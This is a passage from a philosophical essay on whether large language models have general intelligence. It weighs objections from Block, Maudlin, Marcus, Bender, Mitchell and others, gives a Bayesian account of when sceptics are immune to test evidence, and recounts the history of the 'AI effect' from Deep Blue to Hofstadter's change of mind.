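This is a good reason for an enactivist to prefer the first option, but other people can ask why they should save the theory. They could conclude from the success of LLMs that language needs less sense-making than enactivists believed, and leave open whether LLMs make sense of anything. Froese and his co-authors held a similar view in 2023, and his main objection to it now is that it fits badly with the rest of enactivism.

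The first option also has a problem. Thompson's bacterium makes sense of sugar because it will die without food, and an LLM has no comparable need. If an LLM is nevertheless a sense-maker, then either sense-making never depended on having a life to maintain, or something else takes the place of that need in the LLM. Froese leaves enactivists to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life.

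## Doubts about AGI that do not rest on being human or alive

Some people doubt that LLMs are generally intelligent because of how the models produce their answers or how unevenly they perform. They would have the same doubts about an animal or a person that worked in the same way, so their doubts, even if mistaken, are not a form of exceptionalism.

### Block's look-up machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to show that behaviour alone never makes something intelligent. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others. He attacked the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. This view improves on the Turing test because it does not need a judge. Judges can be gullible, as many of ELIZA's users were, or can reject an intelligent machine just for its machine-like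 style.

Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which the second party always replies sensibly. They might give the replies a consistent personality by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, a very simple machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types its second line. When the person answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

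Block imagines a machine that would reply sensibly to anything but, he says, "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

Block applies the same rule to people. In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones's brilliant chess is not evidence that he is clever, even though he is human and alive.

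Block also thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. His argument rules out only one kind of process, so machines that work in other ways could still be intelligent. He says that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as children's intelligence does not belong to the parents who raised them.

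Block could not say exactly what the look-up machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of information processing and suggests it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He argues that a counterexample can show a definition is wrong even if we have no better one, as when a definition of life implies that paper clips are alive. That seems right, but it gives us no way to judge a system that is neither a person nor a look-up table.

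### Why an LLM cannot be a look-up table

Block's table would be too large to fit in the observable universe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 choices for each position in a conversation, so a conversation of only 100 words has 10,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>400</sup>, possible strings. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if every atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need 10<sup>320</sup> universes.

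Most of those strings are nonsense, but too many would remain even without the nonsense. If only ten of the 10,000 words made sense at each position, there would still be 10<sup>100</sup> strings, or 10<sup>20</sup> for every atom. Block considers an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful possibilities for each sentence, and gets 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations.

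An LLM is tiny compared with the table. Even a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would have fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> parameters. The training text is also too small to fill the table. A hundred trillion words contain only about 10<sup>14</sup> different 100-word passages, so almost any long conversation soon becomes one that nobody has had before. An LLM that replies sensibly to such a conversation must be working out its reply by some method far more compact than storing it. LLMs do memorise some passages, but memory cannot explain most of what they write.

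This shows that an LLM is not Block's machine, but it does not show that the LLM's compact method is intelligent. Block pointed out that people in a long test get bored, misread sentences and ramble. A machine that only had to match them might manage with a fairly small set of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. But nobody has built a bag of tricks that can write working software or prove new theorems. If someone did, the tricks would have to be so general that they might resemble the principles of problem solving that Block thought his machine lacked.

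### Whether the size of the table matters

Maudlin, who used the look-up table against Chen and colleagues, wrote on Daily Nous that the table's size is "beside the point". If an unintelligent system that gives all the right answers is even conceivable, being intelligent cannot simply *mean* giving the right answers. Block likewise says his machine only has to be logically possible. He adds that the tapes might fit inside something the size of a human head if matter were infinitely divisible, which he thought physics had not ruled out.

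Block and Maudlin are right about definitions, since a big enough table would seem to satisfy Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI, at least for tasks that people can set and answer by typing. But Chen and colleagues' main argument is an inference to the best explanation, and a table that needs 10<sup>320</sup> universes cannot be the best explanation of a real machine's behavior. So although the table is a good reason not to define intelligence by output, it gives almost no reason to doubt that a particular machine is intelligent.

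The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that Block established even the conceptual point. He asks where the table came from. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by computing some of its answers in advance and storing them, and in principle automatic rules could convert the whole model into a table this way, without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with mental states, we should also credit the table, which is the same program, optimised and with a shorter lifespan. He thinks people call the table stupid because they look at the trivial search procedure and ignore the table itself.

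McDermott also points out that the table would have to store the right pauses as well as the right words, because Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. But a critic can answer that the table merely records thinking that went on elsewhere, as a film of a lecture does. The critic can credit that thinking to the modelling program, as Block credited his machine's intelligence to its programmers. McDermott concludes only that we cannot dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent.

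A different objection comes from *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later article whose title is easily confused with Block's. It argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, Block has not shown that we need to examine a machine's internal processes to judge its intelligence. We can assess an LLM without settling this, because everyone agrees that it does something other than look up whole conversations, and the disagreement is about whether what it does is good enough.

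### Benchmarks and robustness

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus think AGI has not arrived. They replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* in February 2026, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which Seth also uses. That definition does not depend on what a system is made of.

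Marcus and his co-authors mainly object that Chen and colleagues rely too heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill and leaves out most of the complexity of real life. Like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, they warn that developers may train a model for the test. They add that such a model does badly in situations that differ only slightly from the test. They want to see robustness, which means that a system keeps working when conditions change.

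They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes in the data. A student who can answer an exam question with half of it covered has probably learned about the exam rather than about medicine. They make a similar point about the Turing test, which the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and the gullibility of non-experts.

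This objection is reasonable and does not depend on what the system is made of. It is harder to say how much robustness general intelligence requires. People also do badly when conditions change. A good driver from a hot country may drive badly on ice, but nobody concludes that she is unintelligent. Marcus and his co-authors need to show that LLMs are much more brittle than people across many kinds of task, and a few striking failures are not enough to show this.

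### The pigeons and the news sources

Marcus and his co-authors also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons then sorted photographs they had never seen. Marcus and his co-authors say this does not imply that a pigeon can form abstractions or reason flexibly outside the task.

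Critics who compare AI to a pigeon trained to sort photographs are not holding machines to a special standard, since a pigeon has a living body and a brain. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody would infer general intelligence from one skill, and Chen and colleagues rely on a very wide range of skills. If the pigeon could also translate Finnish and debug software, we would have reason to reconsider whether it had general intelligence.

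Their more direct evidence is a 2025 study in which Loru and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, compared how people and LLMs judge the reliability of news sources. Six LLMs and a group of non-experts followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, gathering content and justifying their ratings. The LLMs often reached the same verdicts as the non-experts but relied on systematically different criteria.

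People and LLMs differed most on controversial sources with mixed or incomplete evidence. People often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm judgement, and mentioned missing corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The LLMs tended to give confident verdicts, even when the material they received explicitly described the evidence as uncertain. Loru and colleagues call this "epistemia", meaning that the model produces something plausible instead of weighing the evidence.

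The difference in criteria does not show much by itself. Block's Martians also reason differently from us, and two good editors may distrust the same newspaper for different reasons. The overconfidence is more worrying, because judging well includes knowing when not to judge. But it is also a difference in behaviour, and tests can detect it by recording how confident the answers are as well as whether they match. The study is therefore a better argument for more thorough tests than for giving up on behavioural evidence. It also covers particular models from 2025 or earlier, and researchers could repeat it with newer ones.

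*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) tries to describe the kind of process that makes behaviour intelligent, which Block left out. It lists seven features and applies them to animals, people and machines. One is trying things and revising them. Scout bees do this when they sample different nest sites, mathematicians when they abandon an approach, and LLMs when they generate many answers and discard the weak ones. Another is dealing with uncertainty, as a bee colony does when it waits for enough evidence before committing itself.

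The paper says that machines so far only *display* this handling of uncertainty and the ability to keep working on something over time. This standard is not human exceptionalism, since bees can help to illustrate it. But anyone who relies on the difference between displaying a feature and really having it needs to explain how to tell them apart, or no machine could ever pass.

### How the *Nature* reply looks after GPT-6 Astra

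Some of the reply's claims looked weaker by the end of 2026, most clearly the claim that high scores provide little evidence of how a system copes with novelty. That is true of an exam whose questions resemble the training data, but ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into new game-like environments without telling it the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning between requests. The model also wrote down how unfamiliar games worked as logical rules, in its own shorthand.

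ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, does not regard this as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the world (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). It would now be hard to say that LLMs cope only with what they have seen before, but it is still reasonable to doubt that they can cope with whatever might happen in a hospital or on a building site.

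The economic evidence in the reply is more dated. Marcus and his co-authors claim that even the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but they cite studies from 2023, which predate all the models of 2026. More recent results are mixed. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. Both scores are more than a small fraction, but a system that fails four office tasks in ten is still not reliable.

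The reply also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This forecast depends partly on what firms do with AI. Marcus has since pointed to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026). The rehiring is some evidence that the AI was not good enough, although managers can also misjudge which jobs to hand over.

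Marcus changed his tone somewhat when Astra came out. In October 2025 he had called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators" in a lecture that R&D World reported. On launch day, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the model looked impressive and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra built them. He stressed that his view was very tentative. Nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, which he called the key question, and he suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

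He was much harsher about Huang's announcement a few days later. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that he said Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, and Fortune (2026) reports that he asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he also argued that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI, because progress in areas such as programming does not show general ability.

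### Marcus's bets

Marcus has stated his doubts in a form that machines could prove wrong. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet about AGI with specific tests. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), others added money until the pool reached $500,000, but Musk did not respond.

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet at odds of ten to one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI's progress. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

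Forrester accuses Marcus of changing the standard for AGI, because he helped to develop a published definition but then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The timing weakens part of this accusation, since he and Brundage agreed on the tasks for their bet nearly two years before Astra. But Forrester is right that the hardest tasks are a poor test of *general* intelligence, since very few people could win a Nobel Prize. If AI could do all the easier tasks but none of the Nobel-level ones, Marcus might win the bet and still be wrong about AGI.

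### Bender on form and meaning

The linguist Emily Bender's objection to LLMs concerns their training data. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the connection between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

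Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It can make small talk without being found out. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

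The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment is alive and intelligent, so their argument does not rest on biological exceptionalism. They also allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data connected words to things in the world, whereas Searle thought that attaching a camera to a computer would not help it understand.

The octopus story contains a prediction as well as a conceptual point, and the prediction has not held up well. When Bender and Koller asked the early language model GPT-2 for help with the bear, its replies were useless, but current LLMs give sensible advice. One possible explanation is that text contains more information about the world than Bender and Koller thought. Another is that many newer models have also learned from images, from people's ratings of their answers, and from running their own programs. In that case the original argument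 does not apply to them, because the octopus had only text to learn from.

Somebody who shares Bender's view can still say that sensible advice is not understanding, because the model intends nothing by it. But that would make the bear example irrelevant, since even perfect advice would not count as understanding. The argument would then depend on what an intention is, and its supporters would have to explain why a system trained to pursue a goal over many steps does not have one.

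### Whether there is one thing to measure

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that we can separate cognitive intelligence from physical intelligence. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she listed the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as one of four common fallacies in AI research. She pointed to evidence that people's abstract thinking draws on bodily experience and that emotions and social life shape their reasoning.

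If she is right, it is a mistake to treat "cognitive tasks" as a self-contained set and physical skill as an optional extra. A typed test would then measure only part of intelligence, probably the part that suits LLMs best. However, her evidence is about how people think, and a machine might develop the same abstract abilities in another way. The objection also does not require a living body, so a capable robot could meet it.

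Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, reject the idea that machines are catching up with us. They say there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, according to The Week. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do. They think we fall for an illusion because the systems talk like us. This unevenness is a good reason not to give a machine a single score. But people have many gaps too, and whether unevenness also rules out general intelligence depends on how many gaps a general intelligence can have.

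The philosopher P. D. Magnus goes further and doubts the question itself. In *Turing cycles*, he writes that we should think of human-level intelligence as several related things, a "complicated grab bag of abilities". The history of twentieth-century intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one thing, and how much confusion this causes. So when Chen and colleagues ask whether AI has human-level intelligence, he thinks the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

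Magnus could be right that general intelligence is not a single property even if every result that Chen and colleagues cite is correct. His view also creates a problem for sceptics, because machines cannot lack a property that does not exist. But a concept that covers many different things can still have clear cases. Health is such a concept, and doctors can usually tell a healthy person from a dying one. Chen and colleagues only need LLMs to be a clear enough case of general intelligence, and people who weigh the abilities differently will disagree about whether they are.

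The table lists the results, if any, that each of these sceptics has said would change their mind. "None named" means the work or remarks described above mention no such result.

| Sceptic | Ground of doubt | Result that would change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Good answers can come from a process with no intelligence | None named, though he allows that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems could be intelligent |
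| Maudlin | An unintelligent system could give all the right answers | No output alone would, as he said on Daily Nous |
| Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus | Benchmarks do not show robustness, and similar answers can hide different processes | No single result named; Marcus separately bet on ten tasks with Brundage |
| Bender | A system trained only on form cannot learn meaning | None named, though she and Koller allow that training which connects words to the world might help |
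| Mitchell | Cognitive intelligence may not be separable from physical intelligence | None named |
| Riemer and Peter | Machines' abilities are too uneven to place on a human scale | None named |
| Magnus | Human-level intelligence is not one thing | None named |

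## Whether any test result could change a sceptic's mind

Maudlin says that no output alone could persuade him a machine is intelligent, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect people like him of being unwilling to accept any evidence. Probability theory gives an exact description of what such unwillingness would involve, because it separates how plausible someone finds a hypothesis before a test from how much the result should change their mind.

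### Two ways to be immune to evidence

Bayes' rule describes how a new result should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis. It is simplest in the form of odds. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 1% gives it odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a machine is generally intelligent, and the rival is that it merely mimics intelligence. If an intelligent machine would pass a test 90% of the time and a mimic would pass 9% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 10.

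A sceptic who starts at 1% and sees three independent passes of this kind should multiply her odds by 1,000, from 1:99 to 1,000:99, which is a probability of about 91%. A sceptic with a lower starting probability can still be persuaded, but she needs more passes. If she starts at one in a million, she needs six to reach an even chance.

No test result can change the mind of a sceptic who starts by giving artificial general intelligence a probability of zero, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting probability, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against starting at zero, except for statements that logic alone rules out. He called this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

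A sceptic's view is also immune to test results if she thinks "mere mimicry" predicts every success exactly as well as intelligence does. The likelihood ratio is then one, so a pass doesn't change her probability that the machine is intelligent. This kind of immunity is harder to notice, because she can sincerely give machine intelligence a 1% chance, or even a 40% chance, and still be at the same figure after a thousand passes.

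A ratio only slightly above one has nearly the same effect. If an intelligent machine would pass each test with probability 0.95 and a mimic with probability 0.90, three passes raise a 1% probability of intelligence to about 1.2%. The machine would need about 85 passes in a row to reach 50%. But an intelligent machine would fail one test in twenty, and each failure would halve the odds, so it would typically need about 275 tests.

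Such a sceptic is not necessarily wrong. If the answers to an exam are all over the internet, 0.90 may be a sensible estimate of a mimic's chance of passing, but it is much less sensible for proving a new theorem. People who appeal to "mere mimicry" often don't say what a mimic would be unable to do. If a sceptic gives a mimic a low chance before the test, a pass will count against her view. If she waits for the result and then says that of course a mimic could do it, she has set the likelihood ratio to one.

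A sceptic who thinks a mimic and an intelligent machine are equally likely to pass a test must also think they are equally likely to fail it, so neither result is evidence for or against intelligence. Anyone who takes a chatbot's silly mistakes as a sign of mimicry has to accept that the absence of such mistakes is at least some evidence of intelligence. Believers have the same problem if they count every success as evidence of intelligence and excuse every failure as a quirk of a mind unlike ours.

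In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Mark Halpern starts from the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. He thinks this explains why computers keep performing feats that look like thinking while critics like him go on denying that they think. In his view, each feat shows only that people have found another algorithm. He is unusually consistent, because he also says that if we slowed a computer down and watched every simple step, we would be wrong to call it stupid, since a computer is no more intelligent or stupid than a hammer.

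Halpern's premise about orders is open to evidence, however. It fit programs whose rules a programmer had written out. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out that nobody has ever known how to write exact procedures for basic language comprehension, let alone literary analysis, and LLMs learned to do such things from data. Halpern could reply that engineers ordered the training, but we credit a pupil with what she learns even when a teacher ordered her to study.

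### When three passes count as one

Likelihood ratios from different tests can be multiplied only if the results are independent, meaning that passing one test doesn't make a mimic more likely to pass the next. The results aren't independent if they share a cause.

Suppose there is one chance in ten that the questions for three exams all leaked into a model's training data from the same website. A mimic does as well as an intelligent machine if it was trained on the questions, and always fails otherwise. The first pass then has a likelihood ratio of 10. The second and third add no evidence, because a mimic that passed the first exam must have been trained on the questions for all three. A sceptic who initially gave the machine a 1% chance of being intelligent should therefore raise that to about 9% after three passes, rather than the 91% that three independent passes would justify.

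The table gives the probability that the machine is intelligent after each pass. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how often a mimic would pass.

| What the sceptic assumes | Start | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests, likelihood ratio 10 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| The same ratio for one test, but the questions may all have leaked together | 1% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
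| Mimics pass at 0.90, intelligent machines at 0.95 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Mimics pass exactly as often as intelligent machines | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Machine intelligence is impossible | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Like leaked questions, tuning a model to one style of exam will raise its scores on all such exams together. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite Goodhart's law on this point: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." So a sceptic may be right to be unimpressed by a long list of exam results, because they are not independent evidence. She has less reason to be unimpressed if the model has also written working software and won a game that nobody had played before, because no single leak would explain all of this.

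Failures can share a cause too. LLMs process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, which makes it harder for them to count the letters in a word or spell it backwards. A critic should not treat those two failures as independent signs that a model lacks intelligence.

### Maudlin on knowing that a machine was engineered

On Daily Nous, Maudlin denied that considering what a machine is shows anthropocentric bias. He argued that we first understand intelligence from our own case, then attribute it to others when we have good reason to think they are doing something suitably similar. Matching output is not enough to show this, so it matters that an AI did not grow up or go to school. We use background information about people in the same way, as when we want to know whether someone who answered every question correctly had a phone.

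Bayes' rule supports much of this. A person might reasonably give a stranger a 99.9% chance of being generally intelligent before they speak, and an unfamiliar computer program a 1% chance. Suppose both then give an answer that is 10 times as likely to come from something generally intelligent as from something that isn't. The probability rises to almost 100% for the stranger but only 9% for the program. The person has reached different conclusions by applying the same rule to both, without any bias.

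Knowing where a machine came from can also change the likelihood ratio, as in Maudlin's example of the fake fruit. Engineers train LLMs on human writing to produce similar text, so sounding human is weaker evidence of intelligence in an LLM than it would be in an alien that had never read human writing.

But a teacher can take the student's phone away, and then his right answers count again. Testers can similarly write questions whose answers could not have been in the training data. The machine's origin is still a reason to start with low odds that it is intelligent, but once testers have ruled out copying, it is hard to see why its origin should also be a reason to discount its answers.

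Maudlin's argument would be immune to any test result if no behaviour could ever outweigh the fact that engineers built the machine. He seems to mean more than that output cannot guarantee intelligence, because he has the look-up table in mind. The weaker claim is also true of people, and we can be very confident that someone is intelligent without a guarantee.

A system's outputs can rule out imperfect mimicry, but they cannot distinguish intelligence from perfect mimicry. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1% chance that a system is intelligent and a one-in-a-million chance that it is a perfect mimic, and that otherwise it is an imperfect mimic. Enough good answers will eliminate the imperfect mimics and raise the probability of intelligence to 99.99%, but no higher. If she had started with a 50% chance of a perfect mimic and the same 1% chance of intelligence, the probability of intelligence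 would rise only to about 2%.

So it matters a great deal how likely a perfect mimic was before the test. The chance of a look-up table is negligible, because the table would not fit in the universe. Maudlin would need a reason to expect engineers to build some other perfect mimic.

Maudlin wrote that the inference to intelligence fails "right now", given what we know about how computers came about and how they work. Discoveries about a machine's inner workings could therefore presumably change his mind, even if a test score could not.

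### Whether passing a good test should be enough

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divide criticisms of AI into prescriptive and empirical ones. A prescriptive critic says that, to be AGI, a system must work in a particular way as well as pass the test. An empirical critic says that a certain way of building AI will not succeed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think that passing a well-constructed test is enough to refute an empirical criticism. They reject prescriptive criticisms because they think the test should be sufficient by itself, and should be amended if it isn't.

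The critics whom Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite as ideological make largely empirical objections. Chomsky wrote that the differences between LLMs and human reasoners "place significant limitations on what these programs can do", and a machine could refute this by doing what he says these programs cannot. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply to Marcus's point about symbols that neural networks can learn symbolic representations for themselves, and that a suitable stack of networks can perform the same calculations as any computer program.

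Some criticisms could be of either kind. A critic who says an intelligent machine must have a model of the world might be setting a requirement for how it is built, or predicting that a machine without one will fail in unfamiliar situations. She could clarify which she means by saying what she would conclude if a machine without a world model kept succeeding everywhere.

The claim that a well-constructed test should be sufficient depends on what counts as "well-constructed". The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* criticises Turing for asserting, without argument, that we could conclude a machine was thinking if it convinced some unspecified number of observers for some unspecified time. A test is well constructed only if systems without general intelligence cannot pass it, and to judge that, we need an idea of general intelligence that doesn't depend on the test.

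For some achievements, the method matters as well as the result. A woman who covers 26 miles by taxi has not run a marathon. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika choose examples in which the method doesn't matter, such as the customer who wants a delivery and does not care whether it comes by rail or truck. No test can settle whether intelligence is more like a marathon or a delivery. People who think of intelligence as competence will compare it to the delivery, and for them a sufficiently broad and varied set of tests ought to be enough.

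Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also weaken their position by allowing people to amend a test that turns out to be insufficient. A pass then does not settle the question, and a critic who changes the test after a machine passes it may be following their advice.

### Why a conceptual claim can still be rational

A perfectly forged banknote would pass every test a shopkeeper could run, but it would still be a forgery, because a note is genuine only if the central bank issued it. This is a claim about what "genuine" means, so no examination of the paper bears on it, and someone who makes it is not refusing to look at evidence. Feser makes the same type of claim about intelligence when he says that simulating it is as different from having it as stage magic is from real magic.

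A conceptual claim can be rational even if no experiment could refute it. Mathematics, for example, contains many statements that nobody tests by experiment. People can still challenge such a claim by finding a counterexample or by showing that it implies something its holder would reject.

A sceptic can also define thinking so that no test result could show a machine doing it. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck writes that smart computers do not really think if you insist that thinking can only take place inside the human cranium, but that they do if thinking means making difficult judgements, choosing among plausible alternatives and acting on the choice. A sceptic who adopts the first definition has only told us how she uses a word, and she still needs a reason to think that the location matters.

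A sceptic can also be confident in a philosophical argument without being certain of it. Suppose a philosopher is 90% sure that only living things can be intelligent, and accepts that if she is wrong, competence is what counts. Even tests that proved a machine's competence could then raise her confidence in its intelligence to at most 10%. To raise it further, she would need a reason to doubt her argument.

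Test results can sometimes give a sceptic an indirect reason to change their mind, because few people hold a conceptual claim in isolation from their other beliefs. Froese's view of the living body was part of a theory that led people to expect machines to be bad at language, and he revised his view when machines became good at it.

### Chess and the AI effect

People who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts usually appeal to history. McCorduck, quoted in Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016), wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics said "That's not thinking". People now call this the AI effect, although the psychologists Santoro and Monin have used the same name for a change in what traits people consider essential to being human.

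The computer scientist Larry Tesler made a similar remark in about 1970. People often quote him as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, but Tesler writes in *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

The popular misquotation of Tesler is about what people call AI. Halpern cites a complaint by the computer scientist Martha Pollack that once researchers solve a problem, people see the solution as "just another computer system". That can be a harmless change of label. Tesler's own version is about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore say that whatever a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. Anyone who really used the word this way would start by giving machine intelligence a probability of zero, because they would take a machine's success at any task as proof that the task didn't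 require intelligence.

The best-known example is chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no chess program would ever be able to beat every player. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalls that this seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

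In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who went on to win the match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a *New York Times* story in the Spokesman-Review, reports Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, and he no longer thought the game was as lofty as music or literature, which he said required a soul.

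In the same story, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go or a tax return that didn't lead to an audit. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, kept to his old standard. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He admitted he had got the date wrong, but said he would call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it discarded moves it recognised as useless instead of examining every possibility.

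Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a rematch in 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* says that Dreyfus had written five years earlier that formidable chess computers would always be science fiction. It also says that Selmer Bringsjord proposed a new standard. He argued that chess could in theory be reduced to mathematical operations and that the true test was the ability to create, for example by writing fiction.

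Hofstadter was still unimpressed by Deep Blue many years later. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked, according to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He thought it told us nothing about how people play. But chatbots changed his mind. In a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, he said he had long thought symbols have meaning when they systematically track things in the world. Chatbots still produced nonsense, including a "proof" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd, but much of what they wrote was coherent and sensible. He felt he had to start assigning meaning to their symbols, and he reasoned that meaning implies ideas and ideas imply thinking.

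### Fair and evasive revisions

A standard ought to change if it turns out to measure the wrong thing, and people often find this out only when a machine meets it. The timing of a revision therefore does not show that it is evasive. Four things make a revision fairer:

- There is evidence, apart from the fact that a machine passed, that a system can pass the old test without having the ability that people thought it measured.
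- The critic would apply the new standard to people and animals as well.
- The critic says in advance what would meet the new standard.
- The critic also stops using the old test against machines, for example by citing their past failures at it.

A revision is evasive if the critic's only reason for it is that a machine met the old standard.

By these criteria, it was fair to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. McDermott (1997) pointed out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the machine could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. Davis adds that it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever be on a white one. Hofstadter had thought a champion without general intelligence was almost impossible, so winning at chess would have been very strong evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that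 he was wrong, and people could see this without changing their idea of intelligence.

Many commentators gave a worse reason, that Deep Blue only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. Grandmasters may unconsciously compare a position with 10,000 others they have studied. This looks like insight in a person, but if a computer did it, we would see it laboriously checking all 10,000. A critic who stops calling a machine intelligent once she can see the steps will end up denying intelligence to every machine that anyone understands.

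Later machines made it possible to check whether critics who dismissed Deep Blue for its brute force meant what they said. McCorduck (2019) says in *This Could Be Important* that the game-playing program AlphaZero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself and did not rely on brute force. Those critics should have given AlphaZero more credit, though it was still too narrow to count as generally intelligent.

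Time's *How Hard Is Chess* instead concluded from Deep Blue that chess does not require a mind, just as we conclude from calculators that arithmetic does not. This is reasonable for calculators and Deep Blue, because we have other grounds for thinking they have no minds. But if we reasoned this way about everything a machine might do, no achievement could count as evidence of a mind, because we would conclude each time that the task did not require one.

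Hofstadter does well by these criteria. He named music and literature as harder tests long before machines could write a passable page. When chatbots seemed to fit the account of meaning he had worked out decades earlier, he accepted the result, although he told Kim he found it terrifying and hated it.

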